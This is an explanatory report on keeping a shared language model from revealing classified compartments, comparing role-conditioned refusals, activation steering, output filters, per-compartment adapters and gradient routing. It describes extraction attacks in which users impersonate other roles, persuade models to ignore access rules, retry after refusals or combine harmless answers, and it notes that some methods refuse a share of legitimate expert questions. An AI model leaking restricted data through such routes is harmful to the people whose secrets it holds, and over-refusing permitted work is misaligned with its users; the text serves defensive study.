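The method tends to fail closed, meaning the model refuses when it is uncertain. This is the safer mistake for an agency, but on one legal collection GPT-4o also refused 15 percent of the experts' questions. Saha and colleagues warn that the method adds no protection if someone steals a login or reaches the main model directly. They also note that larger-scale fine-tuning might reduce the gains.

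An agency would have far more than two groups of users. For *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues tested 20 roles in each of two invented companies. In one company, 19 subordinates reported directly to a chief executive, and the other had four departments. The researchers built one dataset by sorting existing questions by topic and assigning each topic to roles, and had GPT-4.1 mini generate the other. Six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters learned to answer or refuse according to a role written before the question.

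These models answered 24 to 50 percent of unauthorized requests. They were better at refusing outsiders with nonexistent roles than colleagues who, like Ana, lacked permission. Models that only had to decide whether to allow a request did better, but the most accurate, which was right 90 percent of the time, still allowed 19 percent of unauthorized requests. Some of the errors may come from the reused dataset, in which automatic sorting set the boundaries between roles and could separate similar questions. Need-to-know can also separate similar files. Almheiri and colleagues did not test adding or changing roles after training, which an agency would have to do whenever someone changed jobs.

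In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) studied a task with a clearer standard for a correct answer. They gave each of 233 public databases four invented roles, each with permission to see particular tables and columns. A model had to turn a question into a database query if the user's role allowed it, and refuse otherwise.

GPT-4o mini, given the access rules in its prompt, refused 71 percent of forbidden requests on the first of two collections of databases. When a model also checked the finished query against the rules, this rose to 86 percent. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B refused 93 percent. On the second collection, which was not in its training, the fine-tuned model refused only 81 percent, and 44 percent of its refusals were mistakes. All three approaches did worse as the rules became longer.

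Klisura and colleagues scored the models with an ordinary program that compared each query with the list of permissions. For a database, that program could enforce the permissions without a model's judgment. An agency would need the model's judgment only for information that isn't labeled with permissions, such as knowledge in a model's weights, and it would have no equally exact way to score the answers in that case.

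### Steering the model's activations

As a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Two methods from 2026 control access by adjusting the activations while the model answers.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that the same question produces different activations depending on the user's permissions, and that the activations for each permission cluster together. Their method, AAAC, calculates the average activations for each of five company departments in a few middle layers. When a user asks a question, the system measures how far its activations h are from the average c for the user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far away, it refuses. In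 between, the system replaces h with

h + α(c − h) − β Σ(cⱼ − h),

where the sum covers the departments whose information the user may not see. With the paper's settings of α = 0.6 and β = 0.02, this moves the activations more than halfway toward the user's own department and slightly away from the others.

Zhang and colleagues tested AAAC on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 11,000 synthetic questions. Attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded 8 to 10 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 31 percent when rules in the prompt were the only protection. Without attacks, AAAC's violation rate was below 1 percent, but this measure counts restricted terms in the answers, so it would miss a secret expressed in other words. AAAC also needs a separate average for each kind of access. Three compartments have eight combinations, and a large agency might need averages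 for hundreds.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small correction to the activations instead of using averages. The researchers found that permissions affect activations mainly in a few directions. In Qwen2.5 7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80 percent of the effect. PERMIT changes the activations only within a small set of such directions, and it adds weights equal to about 0.002 percent of the model's size.

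The tests used documents from a medical management dataset, with four roles and four permission levels for each. Without controls, the models revealed restricted information in about 97 percent of cases. Rules in the prompt reduced this to 9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 42 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, and the better version of PERMIT reduced it to 0 percent for Llama and 2.5 percent for Qwen. When attackers tried to persuade Llama to ignore the rules, its rate with PERMIT rose to 1 percent.

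These are the best results of any method tested with more than two roles, but the restricted information was in the model's input. Each permission level allowed certain fields of a record, such as a patient's name or address, so ordinary software could have removed the forbidden fields before the model read them. The experiment doesn't show that PERMIT can keep a model from revealing what it learned in training. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend adding the method to existing access controls.

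### Checking answers before the user sees them

An agency could also put a filter between the model and the user. If the model leaks on 1 percent of forbidden requests and the filter catches 90 percent of the leaks, secrets reach the user on 0.1 percent of those requests, provided that the filter's failures are unrelated to the model's. The failures are probably related, because an unusual way of asking about the clerk could get past both.

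A filter that looks for forbidden words would catch the clerk's name but not a description of him as the man who worked the night shift and attended the trade fair. Checking answers against a classification guide could miss the leak too, because the guide may place the identities of human sources in C but won't list this clerk as a source. To recognize the leak, the filter would need access to the contents of the C reports. A strict filter can also block too much. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't account for permissions may mix public and protected knowledge in every answer, so a user could get nothing even when public knowledge would have been enough.

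The Pentagon is now testing AI for some of the classification work that a filter would depend on. In a memo dated October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed. ExecutiveGov reports a deadline of 180 days, or early April 2027. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions, which hundreds of officials can now make. According to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (November 24, 2026), the aim is to make the growing volume of classified material easier to manage.

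Public accounts of ACME don't mention checking a chatbot's answers. Still, a filter for those answers could use a searchable record of everything the department has decided to classify. If that record covered compartmented programs, it would be among the most sensitive files the department holds.

The accuracy of ACME's tools is also unclear. The Pentagon did not immediately answer when Lawrence asked which AI models the pilot would use. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce human errors in classification, but that an AI system might make errors faster. He also warned that an adversary could piece together a secret from separately declassified items. An answer filter would have the same weakness if it judged each answer separately.

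### Whether a low error rate is enough

Suppose all these measures together reduce the probability of a leak to 0.1 percent per query. As with repeated extraction attempts, the chance of at least one leak in N independent queries, each with leak probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

For p = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The 300 analysts in the earlier example would reach 1,000 questions on their first day and 97,500 in a quarter with 65 working days.

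| Leak probability per query | Chance of a leak in 1,000 queries | Chance of a leak in 97,500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 62% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 9.3% |

The leak rates above are shares of forbidden requests, and most of what analysts ask is permitted, so the rate across all queries would be lower. If one question in 100 touches on something the user isn't allowed to know, a model that leaks on 1 percent of those leaks on 1 query in 10,000 overall, and it would still almost certainly leak within the quarter.

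Proving that a model is safe enough would also be difficult. To be 95 percent confident that it leaks on fewer than 1 in a million queries, an agency would need to run about 3 million test queries without a leak, and those queries would have to resemble what users really ask.

#### Why the queries are not independent

Leaks tend to cluster. If 1,000 analysts ask exactly the same question and the model gives them all the same answer, the chance of any leak at p = 0.001 is 0.1 percent, rather than the 63 percent for independent answers, but a leak would reach all 1,000 analysts. As with extraction rates, a low average leak rate can also hide a few badly guarded secrets.

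The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but a determined user can learn from each refusal and try again. In the tests by Saha and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini refused every question from laypeople in the two collections used for its training, but attacks using questions from the same collections succeeded 23 to 44 percent of the time. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded only about 0.5 percent of the time, but even at that rate, 139 independent attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success.

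Answers that seem harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. The model might tell Ana about the clerk's night shift on Monday and the trade fair on Thursday, and checking each answer by itself might find no leak. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AAAC does not track what a user learns over several turns of a conversation.

#### Comparison with people

People also leak secrets, so defenders of a shared model can fairly ask that it be compared with existing practice instead of perfection. In 2023, police arrested Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, for posting intelligence documents in an online chat group. Neither vetting nor the threat of prison had stopped him. Even an honest official like Dia may forget which compartment a fact came from.

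This is the right standard but hard to apply, because there seems to be no public figure for how often cleared officials tell colleagues things those colleagues aren't allowed to know. The comparison must also account for how many questions each answers. If Dia answers ten questions a day and slips once in 10,000 answers, she will slip about once every four years. A model with the same error rate that answers 1,500 questions a day will slip about once every seven working days. A wording that gets a secret out of the model may also work again on any copy and from any account, whereas a trick that works on Dia may not work on another official.

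Existing practice also includes access-controlled retrieval. Its permissions can be wrong, but a model without classified training can't reveal a C report that the retrieval system never gave it. A model trained on everything would have to give Ana noticeably better answers about A than retrieval does to justify the extra risk, and none of these experiments tested whether it would.

### When a refusal reveals the secret

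Most of these experiments count a refusal as a success when the user lacks permission, but a refusal can confirm that a secret program exists. Suppose the model refuses 98 percent of Ana's questions about real code names and 5 percent of her questions about invented ones. A single refusal multiplies the odds that a name is real by almost 20. Training the model to refuse fewer innocent questions would make each remaining refusal more revealing. Training it to refuse whenever it is unsure would make each refusal less revealing, but a model that refused enough innocent questions to hide the real secrets would be of little use.

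The agency would do better to train the model to answer Ana as if it had never been trained on anything from C. AAAC goes partway toward this, because it is meant to give each department an answer suited to its permissions and refuse only when the risk is high. To check whether the model did this, the agency would have to compare its answers with those of a second model trained without C, and it could give Ana that second model instead.

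## Separate weights for separate compartments

The cheapest way to give Ana a model that never trained on C is to share one base model among everyone and keep what it learns from each compartment in a separate, small set of weights. Training on C reports then changes only the weights that the system loads for people admitted to C. When Ana asks about the photographs, the system answers without those weights, so the model has no C secrets to withhold and doesn't need to refuse.

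Low-rank adapters can give each compartment its own weights. One adapter is trained on A reports and another on C reports. A layer with the matrix W then becomes W + U_A V_A for Ana and W + U_C V_C for Cho, so no number in Ana's version depends on a C report.

The system chooses the adapter, not the user.

1. Ana logs in, and the system looks up her label.
2. It finds the adapters whose labels her label dominates.
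3. It loads one or more of them and passes her question to the model.
4. It gives the answer the combined label of the loaded adapters and everything in the input window.

As with the retrieval filter, the trusted program compares labels by a fixed rule. Separate adapters also solve Dia's problem with the parking notice, because she can shorten it with the base model alone and the answer carries no compartments. To write to Ana, she opens a session with only the A adapter. If Ben loses access to B, the system gives him Ana's adapter when he asks his next question.

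### AdapterSwap

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration with four open models of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers used pages from 21 public websites, including Booking.com, NPR and the PLOS journals, in place of restricted collections. They trained a separate adapter on each site, making ten passes over its pages.

When a user has access to several adapters, AdapterSwap's selector tries to choose the one that suits the question. It turns the question into an embedding, estimates which site the question most resembles, and considers only adapters the user is allowed to use. When all 21 adapters were available, it picked the right one 69 to 81 percent of the time.

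Fleshman and colleagues tested access control by giving a model the first half of a page from its training data and measuring how well it predicted the second half. They used perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual token. A perplexity of 2.4 means the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 2.4 equally likely tokens at each step.

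| Model | With access | Without access | Best two adapters averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

In the column without access, the selector had to use an adapter trained on another site. Part of the gap may therefore come from using an unsuitable adapter, but most of it seems to come from memorization. When the researchers removed some pages and retrained the site's own adapter, Llama 2's perplexity on those pages rose from 1.8 to 11.9. Training on the rest of the site helped only a little with the missing pages. An adapter trained on C in this way would be about as sensitive as the C reports, and the agency would have to guard the file accordingly.

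The last column shows a problem for Ben and Dia, who hold several compartments. For three of the four models, averaging the two most suitable adapters gave worse predictions than having no access to the right adapter. Fleshman and colleagues also tried averaging every permitted adapter, but left out the results because they were poor.

Public websites may be easier to tell apart than the intelligence compartments they stand in for. A hotel page looks nothing like a biology paper, whereas reports in A and C might both be about ports. That overlap would make selection harder, but it would not weaken the access check, which depends only on labels.

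The selector could also leak a little. AdapterSwap fits it to sample pages from every site, so in an agency, reports from compartment C would influence which of Ben's adapters received his question. A separate selector for each set of compartments, fitted only to documents from that set, would avoid this. Fitting these selectors would take little computing power.

### Permissioned LLMs

*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into definitions that an inspector can check, and gives government clearance levels as an example of the problem. Most of the team works at Oracle.

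A security domain is a collection of records that all require the same credentials. Reports marked only A form one domain and reports marked both A and B form another, because different people are cleared to read them. A domain affects a weight if training on the domain's data changes that weight.

A response is relevant to a user if the model produced it using only weights that the user's domains affected and weights that belong to no domain. Access control is correct if every response to every user is relevant. Ana must not use an adapter trained on A and C together, but a loose reading of the definition would allow it because A affected that adapter. The proof therefore relies on a stronger condition, that no domain outside the user's set affected the adapter.

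Software can fail to do what a proof describes, so Jayaraman and colleagues also define a quantity to measure. Let r(q, S) be a score from 0 to 1 for the model's response to question q with the weights for domain set S in use. Take a user's set Sᵤ and other sets Sᵥ that share no domain with it. The system has an access advantage of α if, on average over questions drawn from Sᵤ,

r(q, Sᵤ) − r(q, Sᵥ) ≥ α.

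An auditor measures this in a game, which for Ana and Cho would go as follows.

1. The auditor logs in with Ana's access and asks a question drawn from A.
2. The system checks the credentials and answers.
3. The auditor logs in with Cho's access and asks the same question.
4. The system checks the credentials and answers again.
5. The auditor scores both answers and passes the system if they differ by at least α.

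The paper offers two kinds of score. The utility gap index compares answer quality, for example how often the answers are exactly right. The domain distinguishability index measures how well a membership inference test, run with the A adapter loaded, can tell A's training documents from C's. Near-perfect membership inference is a sign here that the adapters differ as they should, though it would be alarming in a model that everyone shares.

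#### Activate, Merge and Union

The three designs differ in how they serve a user who can access more than one domain. Activate trains one adapter per domain, loads all of the user's adapters and averages their outputs. Merge trains the same adapters but combines their weights into a single adapter for each set of domains that a user can access. Union trains a new adapter for each such set on all of the set's documents.

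Jayaraman and colleagues tested the designs on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows how many percentage points Llama's exact-match accuracy fell when the auditor replaced the adapters for the right two domains with adapters for other domains.

| Data | Domains | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, questions about hazardous knowledge | 3 | 27 | 21 | 34 |
| GPQA, difficult science questions | 3 | 9 | 5 | 31 |
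| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 10 | 20 | 18 | 59 |
| RCV1, news stories | 4 | 3 | 4 | 24 |

A small gap here mostly means that authorized users got poor answers. With a single domain loaded, the gap on SimpleQA was about 50 points. Activate's gap fell by more than half when it combined two domains, and its performance collapsed beyond two. Merge did better than Activate with three or more domains, but it also declined as the number grew. Union kept its gap even beyond four domains but needed much more training. Mistral gave similar results. The researchers trained each setting only once, so small differences between designs may not mean much.

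#### What an audit would miss

With one domain loaded, the membership tests had AUCs of at least 0.93 on all four collections, for both models. Those scores may partly reflect subject matter instead of training, since the tests compared documents on different topics. A fifth collection, which Jayaraman and colleagues took from the medical dataset PubMedQA, gives a rough check. Software had divided it into ten similar domains, and the utility gap was close to zero. The simplest membership test had an AUC of only 0.81 on Llama and identified 16 percent of training documents at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. A test that compared the model with a reference model still had an AUC of 1.00. An agency whose compartments cover similar subjects should use the stronger test.

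Even a perfect score shows only that the system loaded the right adapter. By the paper's standard, a gap of more than 20 points in exact accuracy is enough to conclude that access control is working, but a system could pass and still give Ana the clerk's name. If the 12 misfiled C reports are in the training set for the A adapter, the auditor would draw questions from them as A reports, because they are marked A, and count the adapter's good answers as a success.

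#### What the proof assumes

The correctness proof cannot rule out this mistake either, because it takes the labels as given. It also assumes that nobody can alter the list of domains attached to a question and that the system identifies each user correctly, so it doesn't cover the case where someone else uses Dia's login and gets Dia's adapter.

The third assumption, which is easier to overlook, is that the base model's weights belong to no domain. Every user's answers depend on those weights. If a vendor had already fine-tuned them on classified reports, C facts would reach everyone, yet each response would still count as relevant. The base must also stay free of classified data after deployment. If Dia corrects an answer during a session with C open, her correction may train only an adapter whose label includes C.

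Neither the proof nor Microsoft's rule for shared assistants covers what a model infers from permitted documents. The proof also gives no protection inside a domain. Ana may be able to extract anything in A, including files her work doesn't require, unless the agency divides A into smaller domains with an adapter for each.

### How many adapters the agency would need

Suppose again that compartment A contains 10,000 reports, B contains 6,000 and C contains 4,000, with no report in more than one. Activate needs three adapters, one per compartment. Union needs four, one for each set of compartments that somebody holds, out of seven possible non-empty sets.

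| Set of compartments | Who holds exactly this set | Reports to train on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | 10,000 |
| A and B | Ben | 16,000 |
| C | Cho | 4,000 |
| A, B and C | Dia | 20,000 |
| B | Nobody | 6,000 |
| A and C | Nobody | 14,000 |
| B and C | Nobody | 10,000 |

Training the three single-compartment adapters means processing 20,000 reports per pass. Training the four adapters for Union means processing 50,000, because each A report goes into three of them. Training one adapter for each of the seven possible combinations of compartments would mean processing 80,000.

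With n compartments, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets, or 1,023 for ten compartments and more than a million for twenty. But an agency needs adapters only for the sets its users hold, so individual work never requires more than one per user. Three hundred analysts need at most 300 adapters, however many compartments exist, and probably far fewer, since people on the same team often have the same access. Jayaraman and colleagues likewise expect real organizations to use only a small share of the possible combinations.

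Changes in access can still require new adapters. If Ben loses B, he can use the existing adapter for A. But if Cho joins A, she needs an adapter for A and C, and the agency has to train it or have her switch between two adapters in the meantime. Shared conversations can also require new adapters, because the model may use only the compartments that every participant is authorized to access. If a new analyst held B and C, a conversation with Ben would need an adapter trained on B alone.

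Activate needs more adapters when reports belong to more than one compartment. A report marked both A and B can't go into the A adapter or the B adapter, because each serves some people who aren't allowed to read it, so it needs its own adapter. If every combination of n compartments occurs, Activate also needs up to 2ⁿ − 1 adapters. The number of users doesn't limit this count, because the documents determine the domains. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't support deep hierarchies of domains with arbitrary overlaps, or scale well beyond a handful of domains.

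### Detachable experts

Adapters are small, which limits how much they can learn. *FlexOlmo* (2025) uses larger removable parts. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so some of its layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects which ones process each token. Developers usually train the experts in such models together, but in FlexOlmo each data owner trains an expert separately on its own documents, and the developers then join the experts without further joint training. Whoever runs the model can include or exclude an expert for each use.

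The developers tested the design on public data and seven specialized collections chosen to resemble closed datasets. Combining a general expert trained on public data with the specialized experts gave an average relative improvement of 41 percent. The combined model outperformed models merged by earlier methods by 10.1 percent on average. It also outperformed an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data with the same amount of computation, which suggests that separate training need not reduce quality much.

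This design would suit the three weapons laboratories better than averaging their weights, at least for access control. Averaging mixes every site's contributions, while Sandia could withdraw its own expert from a FlexOlmo-style model at any time. But the other laboratories could receive that expert only if their staff were allowed to read the reports it was trained on, since it may have memorized parts of them. *FlexOlmo* also relies on domain-aware routing, so an agency that excluded the C expert would have to check that the router contained nothing derived from C.

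### Confining knowledge during training

An agency might prefer to train one model on everything in a single run and then remove parts of it for each user. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, works this way. The gradient determines how training adjusts each weight. Gradient routing uses the label on each piece of data to limit which weights that data can adjust, so that developers can later delete the weights trained on a restricted subject.

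Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed a version called GRAM. They wanted to let trusted users have dangerous knowledge, such as virology, while withholding it from others. GRAM adds a small module for each restricted subject to certain layers of the model. Each layer's output is the sum of a core part and whichever modules are switched on:

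output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training on virology, only the core and the virology module are on.

The main tests used models with 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The researchers compared GRAM with separate models, each trained on data without the subjects it was supposed to lack. GRAM closely matched those models in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost. Training five separate models took five times as much computation as training GRAM. Fine-tuning was also far less effective at restoring a removed subject in GRAM than in a model that had undergone unlearning.

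Low-rank adapters did about as well as GRAM when the system loaded one at a time. When it loaded several, the adapters generally interfered with one another, while GRAM's modules did not. One GRAM training run with four modules can therefore provide 16 combinations, including the one with no modules loaded. This would be very useful for Ben and Dia. However, Roland and colleagues cannot yet explain why GRAM's modules combine more reliably, and they tested only models of up to 5 billion parameters.

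GRAM as tested would not satisfy the rule at the start of this section. In the main experiment, about half of the training batches on a restricted subject also changed the core weights, which every user shares. This makes the model better at the subject but separates the subject less completely. If the subjects were compartments, the core would need the combined label of all of them. An agency could block all of these changes to the core, but would probably lose some quality. Because GRAM trains everything in one run, the training system and the engineers who maintain it would also need access to every compartment. Adapters and FlexOlmo's experts avoid this because each can be trained on a separate network.

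#### Missing and wrong labels

Gradient routing's most unusual advantage is that it tolerates incomplete labels. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the removed subjects equally well, so a lower score meant better removal. GRAM scored 0.60, while data filtering and low-rank adapters both scored 0.85. Those two methods did worse because they had to treat unlabeled documents as general material, so the restricted documents among them trained weights that everyone shares.

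A score of zero isn't realistic even with perfect labels. In a separate test on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, because it had learned most of the language it needed from other stories.

GRAM's tolerance probably arises because labeled documents first specialize a module in their subject, and similar unlabeled documents then mostly change that same module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found direct evidence for this in a related method. Unlabeled documents on the restricted subject changed the removable weights much more than other unlabeled documents did. The pattern was weaker in the weights that stay after removal, and the paper cautions that the size of a change may not fully show its effect.

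This may not help with the 12 misfiled reports, because their labels are wrong rather than missing. When GRAM trains on a C report marked A, the C module is off and can't learn from it, so the report changes the A module and perhaps the core. The agency would have to spot the doubtful markings and treat those reports as unlabeled, which turns on every module. Even then, "mostly" is a weak assurance for a secret as small as the clerk's name.

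Marking errors also tend to follow a pattern, for example when one office misreads a classification guide for years. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) is closer to this situation because the monitors that supply its labels have systematic blind spots. But it concerns unwanted behavior learned through reinforcement learning, not documents. Its method directs what the model learns into adapters and keeps the base model frozen. The experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters for fine-tuning and 8 billion for reinforcement learning, probably the largest yet for gradient routing, according to the paper.

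#### Whether knowledge can be separated at all

Zhang and colleagues think that dividing a model's weights by permission is impractical because privileged knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from general abilities without making the model worse. Their AAAC method adjusts activations instead.

That is probably true of a model that has already learned everything together, as experience with unlearning suggests. It is a weaker objection to methods that separate the data before or during training. GRAM's core performed nearly as well as a model trained on everything, and an adapter never changes the base model. The objection still applies where a restricted subject overlaps heavily with a permitted one, and Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to separate such subjects cleanly. For an agency, though, the overlap mainly threatens quality. Ana's adapter may learn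 a lot about ports from A, which is allowed even if C also covers ports.

### Compared with a separate model for each label

The most secure alternative is to fine-tune a full copy of the model for each set of compartments and run each copy on its own machines. On a shared server, one wrong entry in the table that matches users to adapters could load the C adapter for Ana. If the C model runs on a network that her terminal can't reach, that error can't happen.

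The table compares three designs for the four analysts. It assumes a base model with 7 billion parameters, adapters with 40 million, and 16 bits per weight.

| | Three adapters, loaded together | One adapter per set held | One full model per set held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports processed per pass | 20,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Storage for the trained weights | 240 megabytes | 320 megabytes | 56 gigabytes |
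| Reports to retrain on after an A report is recalled | About 10,000 | About 46,000 | About 46,000 |
| Answers for people with several compartments | Often poor, because adapters interfere | Good in the Union tests | Probably at least as good |

Storing 56 gigabytes for four analysts is practical. Full models for 300 different sets would take 4.2 terabytes, compared with 24 gigabytes of adapters plus one copy of the base model. The operators would also have to keep many full models ready for people who might use them only a few times a day.

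Single-compartment adapters need the least retraining when a document is recalled. Fleshman and colleagues found that retraining one adapter could take up to 80 times less training than fine-tuning on the whole collection again. The union approach loses most of that saving in this example, because removing a report from compartment A means retraining the adapters for Ana, Ben and Dia.

*DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) proposes using only two models. Each trains on documents from a mixture of access levels, and the system combines their probabilities with an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose only one model has trained on C and gives the clerk's name a probability of 0.5, while the other gives it one in a million. An ordinary average would be about 0.25. The harmonic mean, one of the functions the paper suggests, is about two in a million. With that average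 alone, the name is very unlikely to appear, even in answers to Cho, who is allowed to know it. If reports in both models' training data pointed to the clerk, the method would give much less protection.

All of these designs lose some connections between compartments. Suppose A reports describe unusual orders for crane parts at the port, and B reports track the ship that later collects the missile parts. Adapters trained separately on A and B never see both sets of reports, so neither can learn the connection. Loading both adapters for Ben might let the model find it through written reasoning, if the adapters don't interfere with each other. Training on both compartments together gives the model a better chance, but only Ben and Dia are allowed to use the result.

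Ana gets no benefit from anything outside compartment A, so if a report in compartment C discredits a source, Dia still has to warn her.
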